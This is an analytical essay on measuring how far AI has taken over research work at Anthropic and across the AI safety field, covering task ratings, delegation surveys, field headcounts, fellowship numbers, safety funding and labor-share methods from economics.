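Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its AI research and development AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The paper also tracks how well Anthropic oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

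"Led" refers to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which AI does most of a task under a person's supervision. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the ratings. No task reached level 5, full autonomy, but over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher.

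Ratings of specific tasks are more informative than answers to a general question about how much people use AI. However, Claude judged its own contribution, based on what staff had written down. People who do the work should also rate a random sample of the tasks.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also overstate how suddenly the work changed. If AI was already doing large parts of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. Publishing the share of work at every level for both months would show whether this happened.

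The share of work led by AI can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose people at a company do 100 tasks of equal size, and AI then leads 35 more that nobody would have done otherwise. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while people still do their original 100. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog similarly objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes which work a company does.

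The 26% covers all AI research and development. In IT之家's account, only the figures on computing power separate out safety research, and Anthropic warns that these are a poor measure of its safety effort because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. Safety staff could therefore hand over much more or much less than 26% of their work. Anthropic could measure their share by labelling each of the 378 most detailed categories as safety work, other work or both, and reporting each group's ratings weighted by staff hours.

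The oversight figures do cover one safety task. Each week, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' completed work for further review, and about 50 of the most serious go to people. AI therefore does nearly all the reading, but as with Anthropic's search for further security incidents, most of that reading is presumably extra work rather than work people used to do.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure of lost work

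Anthropic's figures for code are even higher. Its *When AI builds itself*, the source of the figure in The Next Web's headline, reports that by May 2026 Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its production software, up from a few percent in February 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports a further rise, based on the company's securities filing. Neither figure separates code for safety research from code for other work.

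People can write more code even as their share of it falls. If Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code after daily output rose eightfold, people wrote about 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all of it. Their output fell only if Claude's share exceeded about 87.5%. Anthropic reports the share only as "more than" 80%, so the figures don't show whether people's output rose or fell.

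Code also varies in value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but counting the code AI writes still doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced.

Human review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's software work, though AI now does some of the review too. An automated reviewer checks every proposed change, and the company found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service.

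An outside assessment supports the view that AI is doing useful work at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Depending on the analysis, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster progress also does not show which tasks people have stopped doing.

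### Asking who used to do the task

Researchers can measure displacement more directly by asking workers whether a person used to do what AI now does. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a survey that did this. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. The sample came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting addresses, so the results should represent American workers reasonably well.

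One in five respondents said AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their teams used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data (7.1% of respondents), followed by reading work documents (5.7%).

Counts of AI use are much higher. Among workers who design computer systems or software, 57% use AI for that task, but only 10% said it does all or nearly all of it. A usage count gives the same weight to someone who asks AI for one suggestion and someone who has handed over the whole task. The question about delegation covers only work that a person used to do and AI now does, so it should exclude most of the extra work that people take on only because AI makes it easy.

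Epoch AI cautions that AI can replace people in a task without displacing them from their jobs. The coworker may have moved to other work, and the question didn't cover how many hours the task had taken. Several members of a team may also have reported the same task. But the question left out tasks that respondents used to do themselves, where AI may have taken over the most.

The answers about time are another reason for caution. Even when AI did most or all of a task, workers reported saving time in only 53% of cases. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, perhaps because people were doing more of the task or doing it better.

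A version for safety teams could ask the following questions about each entry on a fixed task list. Nobody has yet tested them.

1. "Who did this task a year ago: you, a colleague, a contractor, another organization, or nobody?"
2. "Who does it now? If AI does some of it, which level on the 0–5 scale fits best?"
3. "How many hours a month did people spend on it then, and how many do they spend now, including checking AI's work?"
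4. "What does the person who used to do it do with that time?"

Including "you" covers tasks that the Epoch AI question misses, and including "nobody" separates new work from work that someone used to do. The team's lead should combine the answers, counting each task once, and ask the fourth question of the person who used to do the work. For contractors, invoices can confirm when the work stopped and often how many hours it had taken.

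Suppose six members of a ten-person team say that AI now grades answers that a contractor used to grade. It would be accurate to report that 60% of the team described a task AI has taken over, but all six are describing the same 60 hours of work a month. If staff now spend 15 hours a month checking the grades, human work has fallen by 45 hours a month. That figure measures the fall in the team's demand for labor rather than the contractor's loss, since the contractor may have found other work.

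### Hires never made

None of these questions would detect a job that AI prevented from existing. Suppose a safety team plans to hire two engineers to run experiments, but hires no one because it finds that AI agents can run them. Nobody on the team loses hours, and no contractor loses a contract. If the experiments are new, staff will correctly answer that nobody did them a year ago.

The closest evidence is from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, agents that staff used interactively were running for six hours for every hour that staff worked.

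AI replacing junior hires would produce this pattern, but the number of junior jobs may still have risen if total hiring grew fast enough. An hour of agent work also does not equal an hour that a person would otherwise have worked, because one employee can run several agents at once. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to track the agents and by monitoring their work, so some of the time that AI saves goes into managing it.

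Hiring managers at Anthropic also now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and carrying out tasks. The safety organizations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected a similar shift within two to five years. That shift may already have started at Anthropic, though the Anthropic findings cover all staff, not safety teams specifically.

To measure hires that were never made, researchers need a record of what an organization planned before it knew what AI could do. Safety teams could keep dated copies of their hiring plans and record why they cancel, delay or redefine a post. The possible reasons should include AI, too little money, no suitable candidates and nobody to supervise a new hire. Managers should record the reason when they make the decision, because a year later they may overestimate how much AI mattered.

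Hiring plans are imperfect evidence, since teams often request more positions than they expect to get, and a manager who already counts on AI may never propose the position. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing teams that do similar work but adopted AI agents at different times. If planned hiring fell first in the teams that adopted agents first, and their budgets had not changed, AI would be a likely cause. Most safety organizations are too small for this comparison, so several would have to share their plans.

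## Counting the people who work on AI safety

A headcount of the whole AI safety field adds up the results of many teams' staffing decisions. One team may cancel a post because AI can do the work, while another creates three new ones. Two estimates by Stephen McAleese put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, where an FTE is one full-time worker or several part-time workers who add up to one. The field has clearly grown, but it is hard to say how fast.

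### From a list of organizations to a total

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety staff, so a headcount starts with a list of organizations. The counter estimates how many people work at each one, multiplies this by the share of their work that concerns safety, and adds up the results:

*H*<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *n*<sub>i,t</sub> × *f*<sub>i,t</sub>

Here *n*<sub>i,t</sub> is the number of staff at organization *i* in year *t*, and *f*<sub>i,t</sub> is the share of their work that counts as AI safety. An institute with 40 staff that spends a quarter of its time on AI safety contributes 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs). For earlier years, a researcher can look for old staff lists or assume how each organization grew.

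McAleese (2025) found organizations for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's publications, and the final number was "an intuitive guess". For organizations that also did other work, McAleese also guessed what fraction of the staff focused on AI safety.

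The first version listed 70 technical organizations, from Google DeepMind to researchers working alone, and 45 non-technical ones that do policy, advocacy and similar work. A revision raised the number of non-technical organizations to 49. The totals were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022.

In the 2022 estimate, McAleese counted 277 technical FTEs, rounded this to 300, and gave a range of 99 to 558. The ends of the range are the sums of the lowest and highest plausible figures for each organization, so the range is too wide if some guesses were too high and others too low. But it does not account for organizations McAleese had not found, and there turned out to be many.

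### Why the growth rates disagree

If the number of technical staff doubled from 300 to 600 in three years, it grew by 26% a year (1.26³ ≈ 2). McAleese, however, reports 21%. That figure comes from an exponential curve fitted to yearly totals for 2010 to 2025, most of which are projections. The model uses each organization's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding.

McAleese confirmed this after a reader who remembered the field in 2015 questioned that year's total of about 50 FTEs. The reader would have guessed 30 at most. Google DeepMind accounts for 30 of the 50 because it was founded in 2010 and the count applies its estimated 2025 technical safety staff to 2015. McAleese agreed that the early figure was probably too high.

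Projecting today's staff backward raises the early totals, which lowers the growth rate. It also hides all growth inside organizations. Anthropic, for example, has 40 technical FTEs in every year from 2021, although McAleese's own estimate for 2022 was 15. On the 2025 list, the organizations that existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, well above the 300 that McAleese estimated at the time. Starting from 386 gives a third growth rate:

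| Calculation | Technical FTEs | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The two published totals, 2022 and 2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% |
| Curve fitted to the 2025 list, 2010–2025 | All years | 21% |
| The 2025 list alone, 2022–2025 | 386 to 604 | 16% |

The 26% has the opposite problem, because the second list is more complete than the first and some of the apparent growth consists of organizations that McAleese had previously missed. This matters more for non-technical work, where the published totals imply growth of 71% a year. Of the 489 FTEs in that table, 128 work at organizations that existed in 2022 but were not on the earlier list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Another 195 work at organizations founded since then, including 50 at the European AI Office.

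The results would also change with a different assumption about past growth. The 2022 model's growth rate of 28% a year is based on the assumption that each organization grew steadily from zero. McAleese points out that this would be wrong for organizations that expand quickly and then level off. Actual headcounts, for example from archived team pages, would be better than this assumption, at least for the largest organizations.

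Another reader noticed that the figures for earlier years also rise with each new count. The estimate for 2016 went from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who have worked in the field for years, and that the true current total might therefore be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese attributed the higher figures partly to the longer list and partly to the new assumption about past staff. The reader's correction is probably too large, because the new assumption would raise the earlier figures even if no one had been missed.

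### Errors in individual entries

Readers also found mistakes in the list itself. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety hackathons, appeared twice in the first version, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced both with a single entry of 30.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated its technical staff at 18 FTEs, while the technical list has 10. The non-technical list has 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A staff member there replied that the center covers a very broad range of topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. Some of that quarter is technical evaluation, which may belong on the technical list instead.

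These two corrections would add 8 FTEs and remove about 19, which changes the total for the field by only 1%. But CHAI's entry was too low by almost half, and Leverhulme's was about four times too high. Errors like these make it unwise to compare individual organizations or small categories. They may cancel out in a large total, but this is uncertain because only a few organizations have publicly corrected their entries.

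The CHAI researcher's broader objection was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than people working on AI safety. Many university researchers do safety work outside any such organization, and several Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a researcher who splits their time between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. The count leaves out such people, along with staff at organizations that avoid the word "safety".

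Starting from jobs instead of a list of organizations would help count the safety workers the list misses. The classifier that Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita built for job postings, if adapted to AI safety, could find safety jobs at a bank or a university, but not jobs that were never advertised. A combined approach might use the list for known organizations and a sample of job postings to estimate how much the list leaves out.

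### Newer counts cover only parts of the field

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field and lists a reliable headcount for 2026 among the things still missing. It does give some partial figures. One estimate puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60, whereas McAleese's list has a single large funder, Open Philanthropy, with 15 FTEs. Another funder, Longview Philanthropy, grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. If McAleese's model included Longview, it would show 10 grantmakers from the beginning and no growth.

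The best-known count from 2026 covers safety staff at the leading AI companies. It comes from a March Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which calls it a "rough estimate". According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Together these companies employ more than 11,000 people, so safety staff make up about 3.4%.

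This is far more than McAleese found a few months earlier. The 2025 lists have 85 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs at the first three companies, and none at xAI. OpenAI has 25 FTEs on those lists, compared with roughly 200 in Mentat's summary. About half a year of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. McAleese estimated lab staff from published research and counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Mentat notes that Olson's method is undisclosed and that a "safety" role could also mean policy work, or trust and safety, which deals with harmful uses of a company's products.

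The choice of definition affects the field's total. Replacing McAleese's 105 FTEs at these companies with Olson's 373 would raise the 2025 estimate from 1,100 to about 1,370. Someone who compared the two totals without noticing the change in definition would conclude that the field had grown by a quarter.

The 3.4% share is also a poor measure of change, because it depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. If a company doubles its staff but keeps the same safety team, the share halves even though no safety work has disappeared.

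Publications offer another indirect measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. This measures the share of a company's published research that concerns safety, but not how many people worked on it. A paper by two people counts as much as a paper by twenty, and unpublished work does not count. The measure would become even less reliable as AI takes over more research, because a team could publish more papers with fewer people.

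### Whether trainees count

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field. Fellowships are temporary placements, often with a mentor, and many people use them to enter the field. Żurek also guesses that the number of people who graduate from governance programs each year is in the mid-hundreds.

There is a good case for counting fellows, because they do paid safety work. MATS, for example, pays its fellows a stipend to research alignment, security and governance. But most fellows should count as much less than one FTE. A full-time fellowship of ten weeks, the length of the MATS program in autumn 2026, is 10/52 of a year, or about 0.19 FTE. If every fellow worked full time for ten weeks, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would add 385 to 480 FTEs. If they all worked quarter-time over the same period, they would add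 only about 100 to 120.

Counting trainees can greatly increase the total for a single organization. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the program takes about 120 fellows per cohort and is moving to three cohorts a year. At ten weeks each, these fellows would add up to about 69 FTEs. McAleese's 2025 list gives MATS 20 FTEs, presumably its staff. The 2022 count included some trainees, because McAleese added about 80 people outside the listed organizations, among them fellows, graduate students and independent researchers. The 2025 list has no such group.

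Adding up program graduates would also count some people twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (Clay) examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs. About 21.5% had taken part in at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done another one afterward. Someone who completes two programs in 2026 should be counted once in a count of people, but a count of FTEs should include their time in both programs.

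It is also unclear how many fellows stay in the field. Clay found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, but warns that this was a quick judgment, made partly with AI tools and without a formal definition. Clay also counted only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Żurek doubts that the true figure across all programs is much above 80% and gives several reasons why it might be lower, especially for short or remote programs.

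If 80% of 2,000 fellows took new safety jobs, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year and more than double. That seems unlikely given the shortage of people to supervise newcomers. Perhaps fewer fellows stay, many already had safety jobs, or the headcounts leave out a lot of people.

The sensible solution is to publish totals with and without trainees. This matters for measuring automation because the numbers of trainees and employees could move in opposite directions. If organizations gave junior tasks to AI and hired fewer junior researchers while fellowships expanded, a count that included fellows might show more junior researchers, but a count of employees alone would show fewer.

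### Net change and the movements behind it

A headcount gives only the net change in people, not how much work AI created or automated. McAleese's two technical lists show how much movement a net figure can leave out. The table compares the 277 FTEs from 2022 with the 604 from 2025, matching organizations by name or leader.

| Reason for the change | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organizations founded in 2023 or later | +238 |
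| Organizations from 2022 or earlier that the first list did not name | +143 |
| Organizations on both lists that grew | +90 |
| Organizations on both lists that shrank | −34 |
| Organizations that closed or dropped off the list | −30 |
| People outside the listed organizations, whom McAleese no longer counted | −80 |
| **Net change** | **+327** |

The net gain of 327 FTEs consists of 471 added and 144 removed, but 143 of the additions and 80 of the removals come mainly from changes in whom McAleese counted. Errors in individual entries affect the other rows too. CHAI accounts for 15 of the 34 FTEs lost at shrinking organizations because its entry fell from 25 to 10. Using the figure of 18 from CHAI's own researcher would reduce that loss to 7.

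Even accurate figures on organizations would provide little information about tasks. McAleese assigns each technical organization to one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs count as interpretability, although its job advertisements also describe other kinds of alignment work. A change in an organization's work can also be recorded as a closure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed what it did, but the technical list shows it as closing in 2024 with 10 FTEs, and the non-technical list shows it as an advocacy organization founded in 2024 with 5.

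A more useful headcount would group each organization's staff by main task and record who joined, who left and who moved between tasks. Companies could supply some of this data, since the GovAI proposal already asks them to report how many researchers they have. The figures below are invented.

| Main task | Start | Joined | Left | Moved in | Moved out | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running evaluations | 40 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 26 |
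| Overseeing AI agents | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| Policy work | 20 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| **Total** | **60** | **21** | **11** | **12** | **12** | **70** |

An ordinary headcount would show growth of 10 FTEs. The fuller count shows that evaluation work lost 14 FTEs and overseeing AI agents gained 22, more than half of whom came from evaluation. This pattern would fit a team that had automated much of its evaluation work and gained a new task, but also one that had simply lost interest in evaluations.

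To tell these apart, the organization needs to record the reason for each change, as it would for canceled hires, and whether it refilled the posts of people who left. If all eight people who left evaluation work moved to other employers and the team replaced six of them, only two posts disappeared. People with several tasks should divide their FTE among the rows, or a researcher who spends 45% of the week overseeing agents would count entirely as an evaluator.

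The total can still be used to check other methods. Suppose this team's time records suggest that new tasks and extra volume added 30 FTEs of work, while AI took over 12. If people work the same hours as before, the headcount should have risen by about 18. It rose by only 10, so the records either overstate the added work or miss some of what people stopped doing.

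## Separating task change from growth in funding

Before linking a change in staff numbers to AI, a researcher has to work out how much of the change is due to funding. Simple arithmetic helps. Economists have a more elaborate method for whole industries, but several of its assumptions don't hold for safety work. The public data on safety funding also have large gaps.

### Funding, pay and the labor share

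The number of people a field employs depends on how much it spends, what share of that goes to staff, and what each person costs:

headcount = funding × labor share / pay per person

"Funding" here means money spent during the year, and headcount is in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't depend on any theory about AI. In this invented example, funding rises by 60% and pay by 15%, while the labor share falls from 80% to 70%.

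| | Before | After | After, with the labor share still at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $100 million | $160 million | $160 million |
| Labor share | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Pay per person | $200,000 | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| **Headcount** | **400** | **487** | **557** |

Headcount rises by 22%, but it would have risen by 39% if the labor share had stayed the same. The difference is 70 posts.

A labor share can fall because experiments have become more expensive, so the fall here doesn't show that AI replaced 70 people. Spending on things other than pay grew from $20 million to $48 million, which is $16 million more than it would have been at the old share. If the extra money paid for experiments on larger models, the labor share fell without AI taking over anyone's tasks.

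This is a real possibility in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest private funder. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how the funder encourages the organizations it supports to plan larger budgets for computing and higher salaries. More computing lowers the labor share, and higher salaries raise pay per person. Both reduce the number of people employed per dollar, even if AI does none of their work.

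The opposite mistake is also possible, because AI can take over a lot of work without much change in the labor share. In Anthropic's trial of automated researchers, five agents cost about $130 for work compared with $1,200 of a person's time. Suppose a team spends $8 million on pay and $2 million on everything else. It gives AI tasks that used to cost $1.2 million in pay, spends $130,000 on agents at the same cost ratio, and uses the savings to hire people for other work. AI has taken over 15% of the paid work, but the labor share has fallen only from 80% to 78.7%.

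A rising headcount does not rule out automation. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can make human work more valuable until AI can do the whole job, so a company may keep hiring as long as an essential activity, such as setting research direction, still needs people.

### How economists split the wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo used labor shares to estimate displacement and reinstatement across the US private sector. They divided the change in the total wage bill into four parts:

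- The productivity effect is the same as in their task model. They measured it as growth in GDP per person.
- The composition effect arises when economic activity moves between industries with different labor shares, such as from farming to manufacturing.
- The substitution effect arises when the price of labor changes relative to the price of capital. This can change the labor share even if people and machines keep the same tasks.
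- The change in task content is whatever change in industries' labor shares the substitution effect does not explain.

For a single industry, the last part is:

change in task content = Δln *s* − (1 − σ)(1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>)(Δln *W* − Δln *R* − *g*)

Δln means a change in logarithms, which is close to a percentage change when the change is small. The labor share is *s*, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is its starting value. *W*, *R* and σ again stand for the wage, the cost of renting capital and the ease of substituting one task for another. The last term, *g*, is how much faster labor productivity grows than capital productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.8, based on an earlier estimate, and found that other reasonable values made little difference.

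The change in task content is still a net figure. To split it, they assumed that over any five years an industry either automates tasks or creates them, but not both. They counted an industry's whole average change over the five years as displacement if it was negative and as reinstatement if it was positive. They then added up the industries, weighting each by its share of the total wage bill.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
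|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person in the population | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

The composition and substitution effects were small in both periods. Displacement and reinstatement nearly balanced before 1987, but over the next thirty years displacement was twice as large, and the gap reduced the demand for labor by about 10%.

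Since task content is a residual, it could reflect something other than automation and new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by comparing it with more direct measures. Task content moved against labor in industries where robots had spread further, and toward labor in industries that employed more people in occupations with many new job titles on Lin's lists. The relationships are in the expected direction but fairly weak, since each measure on its own explains between 8% and 18% of the variation between industries.

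### Why the split understates both effects

The five-year assumption fails when an industry automates some tasks while creating others. The two changes partly cancel out, so the rule measures only the net change. In this hypothetical example, two kinds of safety work have equal wage bills.

| | Automation | New tasks | Net change | What the rule records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | −6% | +4% | −2% | Displacement of 2% |
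| Governance | −1% | +3% | +2% | Reinstatement of 2% |
| **Average** | **−3.5%** | **+3.5%** | **0%** | **1% of each** |

The true figures are 3.5% for both displacement and reinstatement, but the rule gives 1% for each. If the researcher treated all safety work as one industry, the rule would give zero for both. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds wherever an industry had both displacement and reinstatement within five years. In AI safety, the same team can adopt AI agents and start auditing them in the same month, so the lower bound could be far too low to be useful.

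Shorter periods and smaller categories would capture more of the movement, but also more error. Acemoglu and Restrepo used five-year averages to limit the influence of errors in the labor-share data. When they used yearly changes instead, their estimates of displacement and reinstatement were both larger. The larger estimates are not necessarily more accurate, because a random error that lowers a share one year and raises it the next looks like displacement followed by reinstatement.

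Safety work presents further problems, mainly because most safety organizations give their research away. A car maker's value added depends on what customers pay for its cars, but free research has no sale price, so accountants usually value it at what it costs to produce. If AI helped a team complete twice as many evaluations on the same budget, the team's measured output would not change, and the measured productivity effect would be zero. A researcher could use funding in place of value added, but funding shows what donors and governments were willing to pay rather than how much work the team completed.

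The method also assumes that employers keep hiring until another worker would add no more value than the cost of employing them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this their critical assumption. A safety organization that has the money for more researchers but nobody to supervise them stops hiring well before that point.

Nobody seems to have estimated σ for safety research either, and it could matter a lot there. Suppose computing prices fell by 20% in the first example, where pay rose by 15% and the labor share fell from 80% to 70%. With *g* set to zero for simplicity, task content falls by about 15% if σ is 0.8. If computing could easily replace people and σ were 2, task content would fall by about 6%, because the change in prices would explain the rest of the fall in the labor share.

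Contracting out can look like automation too. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that offshoring shifted task content against labor, because firms bought services from abroad instead of paying their own staff. A safety team that pays another company to write test questions would show a falling labor share even though people still write every question. The accounts therefore need a separate line for contractors' labor.

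### What is known about safety funding

No public series covers all spending on AI safety from 2022 to 2026. Figures for private funders are the most complete, but they are usable only from 2024. The table combines Coefficient Giving's own figures with estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
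|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 |
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety team only | 46 | 157 | – |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 35 | 30 |

Measured funding growth depends heavily on the series used. Coefficient Giving's safety funding grew by 109% between 2024 and 2025 on the broader definition, but by 241% in the narrower series, from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The *Bulletin* gives another figure for 2025, $400 million, based on public grants from two of the organization's funds.

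With the smaller funders included, the *Bulletin*'s figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants of its own. Many of the figures are also best guesses, such as the 2026 estimate for Longview, which assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

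The equation for headcount requires figures for spending rather than commitments. Coefficient Giving describes grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. Together, these grants add about $138 million to its 2026 commitments but only about $58 million a year to what the two organizations can spend. In August 2026, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, and the people this money pays for may not start work until 2027 or later. Researchers should spread each grant over the years it covers or, better, use the recipients' accounts.

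Funding is harder to measure for the years before 2024. *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* compiles grants from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Its first version reported a steady decline in funding since 2022, but the author withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed to missing sources. One reader calculated from the original data that grants for long-term risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, but that category combines AI with pandemics, so the figure doesn't show how AI safety funding changed. Another reader warned that the largest funder's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. An apparent fall in funding may therefore mean only that a funder has been slow to publish its grants.

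These lists also leave out public money. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute pay their staff from public budgets, so a total for the field would have to include figures from government accounts.

The largest gap is in data on companies' spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but could not separate the cost of staff. Anthropic's more recent filing to go public reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). None of these figures isolates spending on safety work.

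The headcount equation can at least test whether two sources describe the same field. Dividing the $550 million for 2025 by the roughly 1,100 FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives $500,000 per person. With a labor share of 70% to 80%, average pay would be $350,000 to $400,000, which seems too high for a field with so many nonprofits. The real discrepancy is larger because the headcount includes company and government staff, whom these funders mostly don't pay. Some of the money is probably for later years, and some pays people whom the headcount missed. Until someone matches the two sources organization by organization, they can't be used together to calculate a labor share for the field.

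### Computing as a share of spending

One of the 14 metrics in the GovAI proposal would provide some of the missing data. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies report the capital share of their research and development:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

If AI takes over work from researchers, more of the research budget should go to computing and less to pay. Chan and colleagues think companies could easily report this split, since they already track research spending for budgets and taxes. But they warn that computing's share can also rise because of bigger training runs, changes in the price of computing, or waste.

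They would therefore read it alongside a metric that breaks down computing by use. The most relevant use is internal inference, which means running trained models inside the company, for example as coding or research agents. If internal inference grows faster than the computing that serves customers, automation is a more likely explanation than company growth.

Public figures allow only a rough minimum estimate of computing's share of research and development (R&D) spending, and only for one company. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, which leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including all staff. Even if the whole remainder went to R&D, computing would make up 59% of R&D spending, so the true share was probably higher. We can infer almost nothing about safety teams from this figure because training leading models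 accounts for so much of the total.

A safety team would need to split its computing costs further, since AI is often what the team studies. Suppose the field in the first example spends $32 million of its $48 million in non-pay money on computing for experiments, $4 million on running AI agents that do research tasks, and $12 million on rent, travel and other costs. Its capital share is 22.5%, but only 2.5% of its spending goes to AI that does the work of staff. More expensive experiments would raise the capital share but not the share spent on AI that does the work of staff. Teams that get free or discounted access to a company's models should record what the access would normally cost, or the computing will be missing from the accounts.

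The $4 million would still include extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so even this narrower figure needs checking against records of who previously did each task.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect of funding

The simplest way to reduce the influence of funding is to compare shares of working time instead of counts of people or tasks. If a grant expands a team from ten people to twenty and the mix of work stays the same, the hours spent on each task double, but each task's share of the total doesn't change. Growth in team size alone therefore doesn't explain a change in the shares.

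Funders' priorities can change the shares too. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organization that will work on rigorous alignment research. Once Resolution has hired its staff, alignment research will probably take up a larger share of the field's time even if AI has changed nobody's tasks. Averaging the changes in shares within each existing organization would avoid this problem, unless a funder asks an existing team to change its work.

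A sudden change in funding that has nothing to do with AI can show how money alone affects tasks. The best-known case is the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose philanthropic fund had become a major supporter of AI safety. Researchers could compare organizations that depended on FTX money with similar ones that did not. Suppose that a year later, new tasks take up 6% of working time in the first group and 10% in the second. If the groups had similar shares before the collapse, the loss of funding probably accounts for the 4-percentage-point difference.

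FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a study that only compared safety work before and after that month could not separate the effect of losing funding from the effect of ChatGPT. The study also needs to compare the group that lost FTX funding with one that did not, since both were working when ChatGPT came out.

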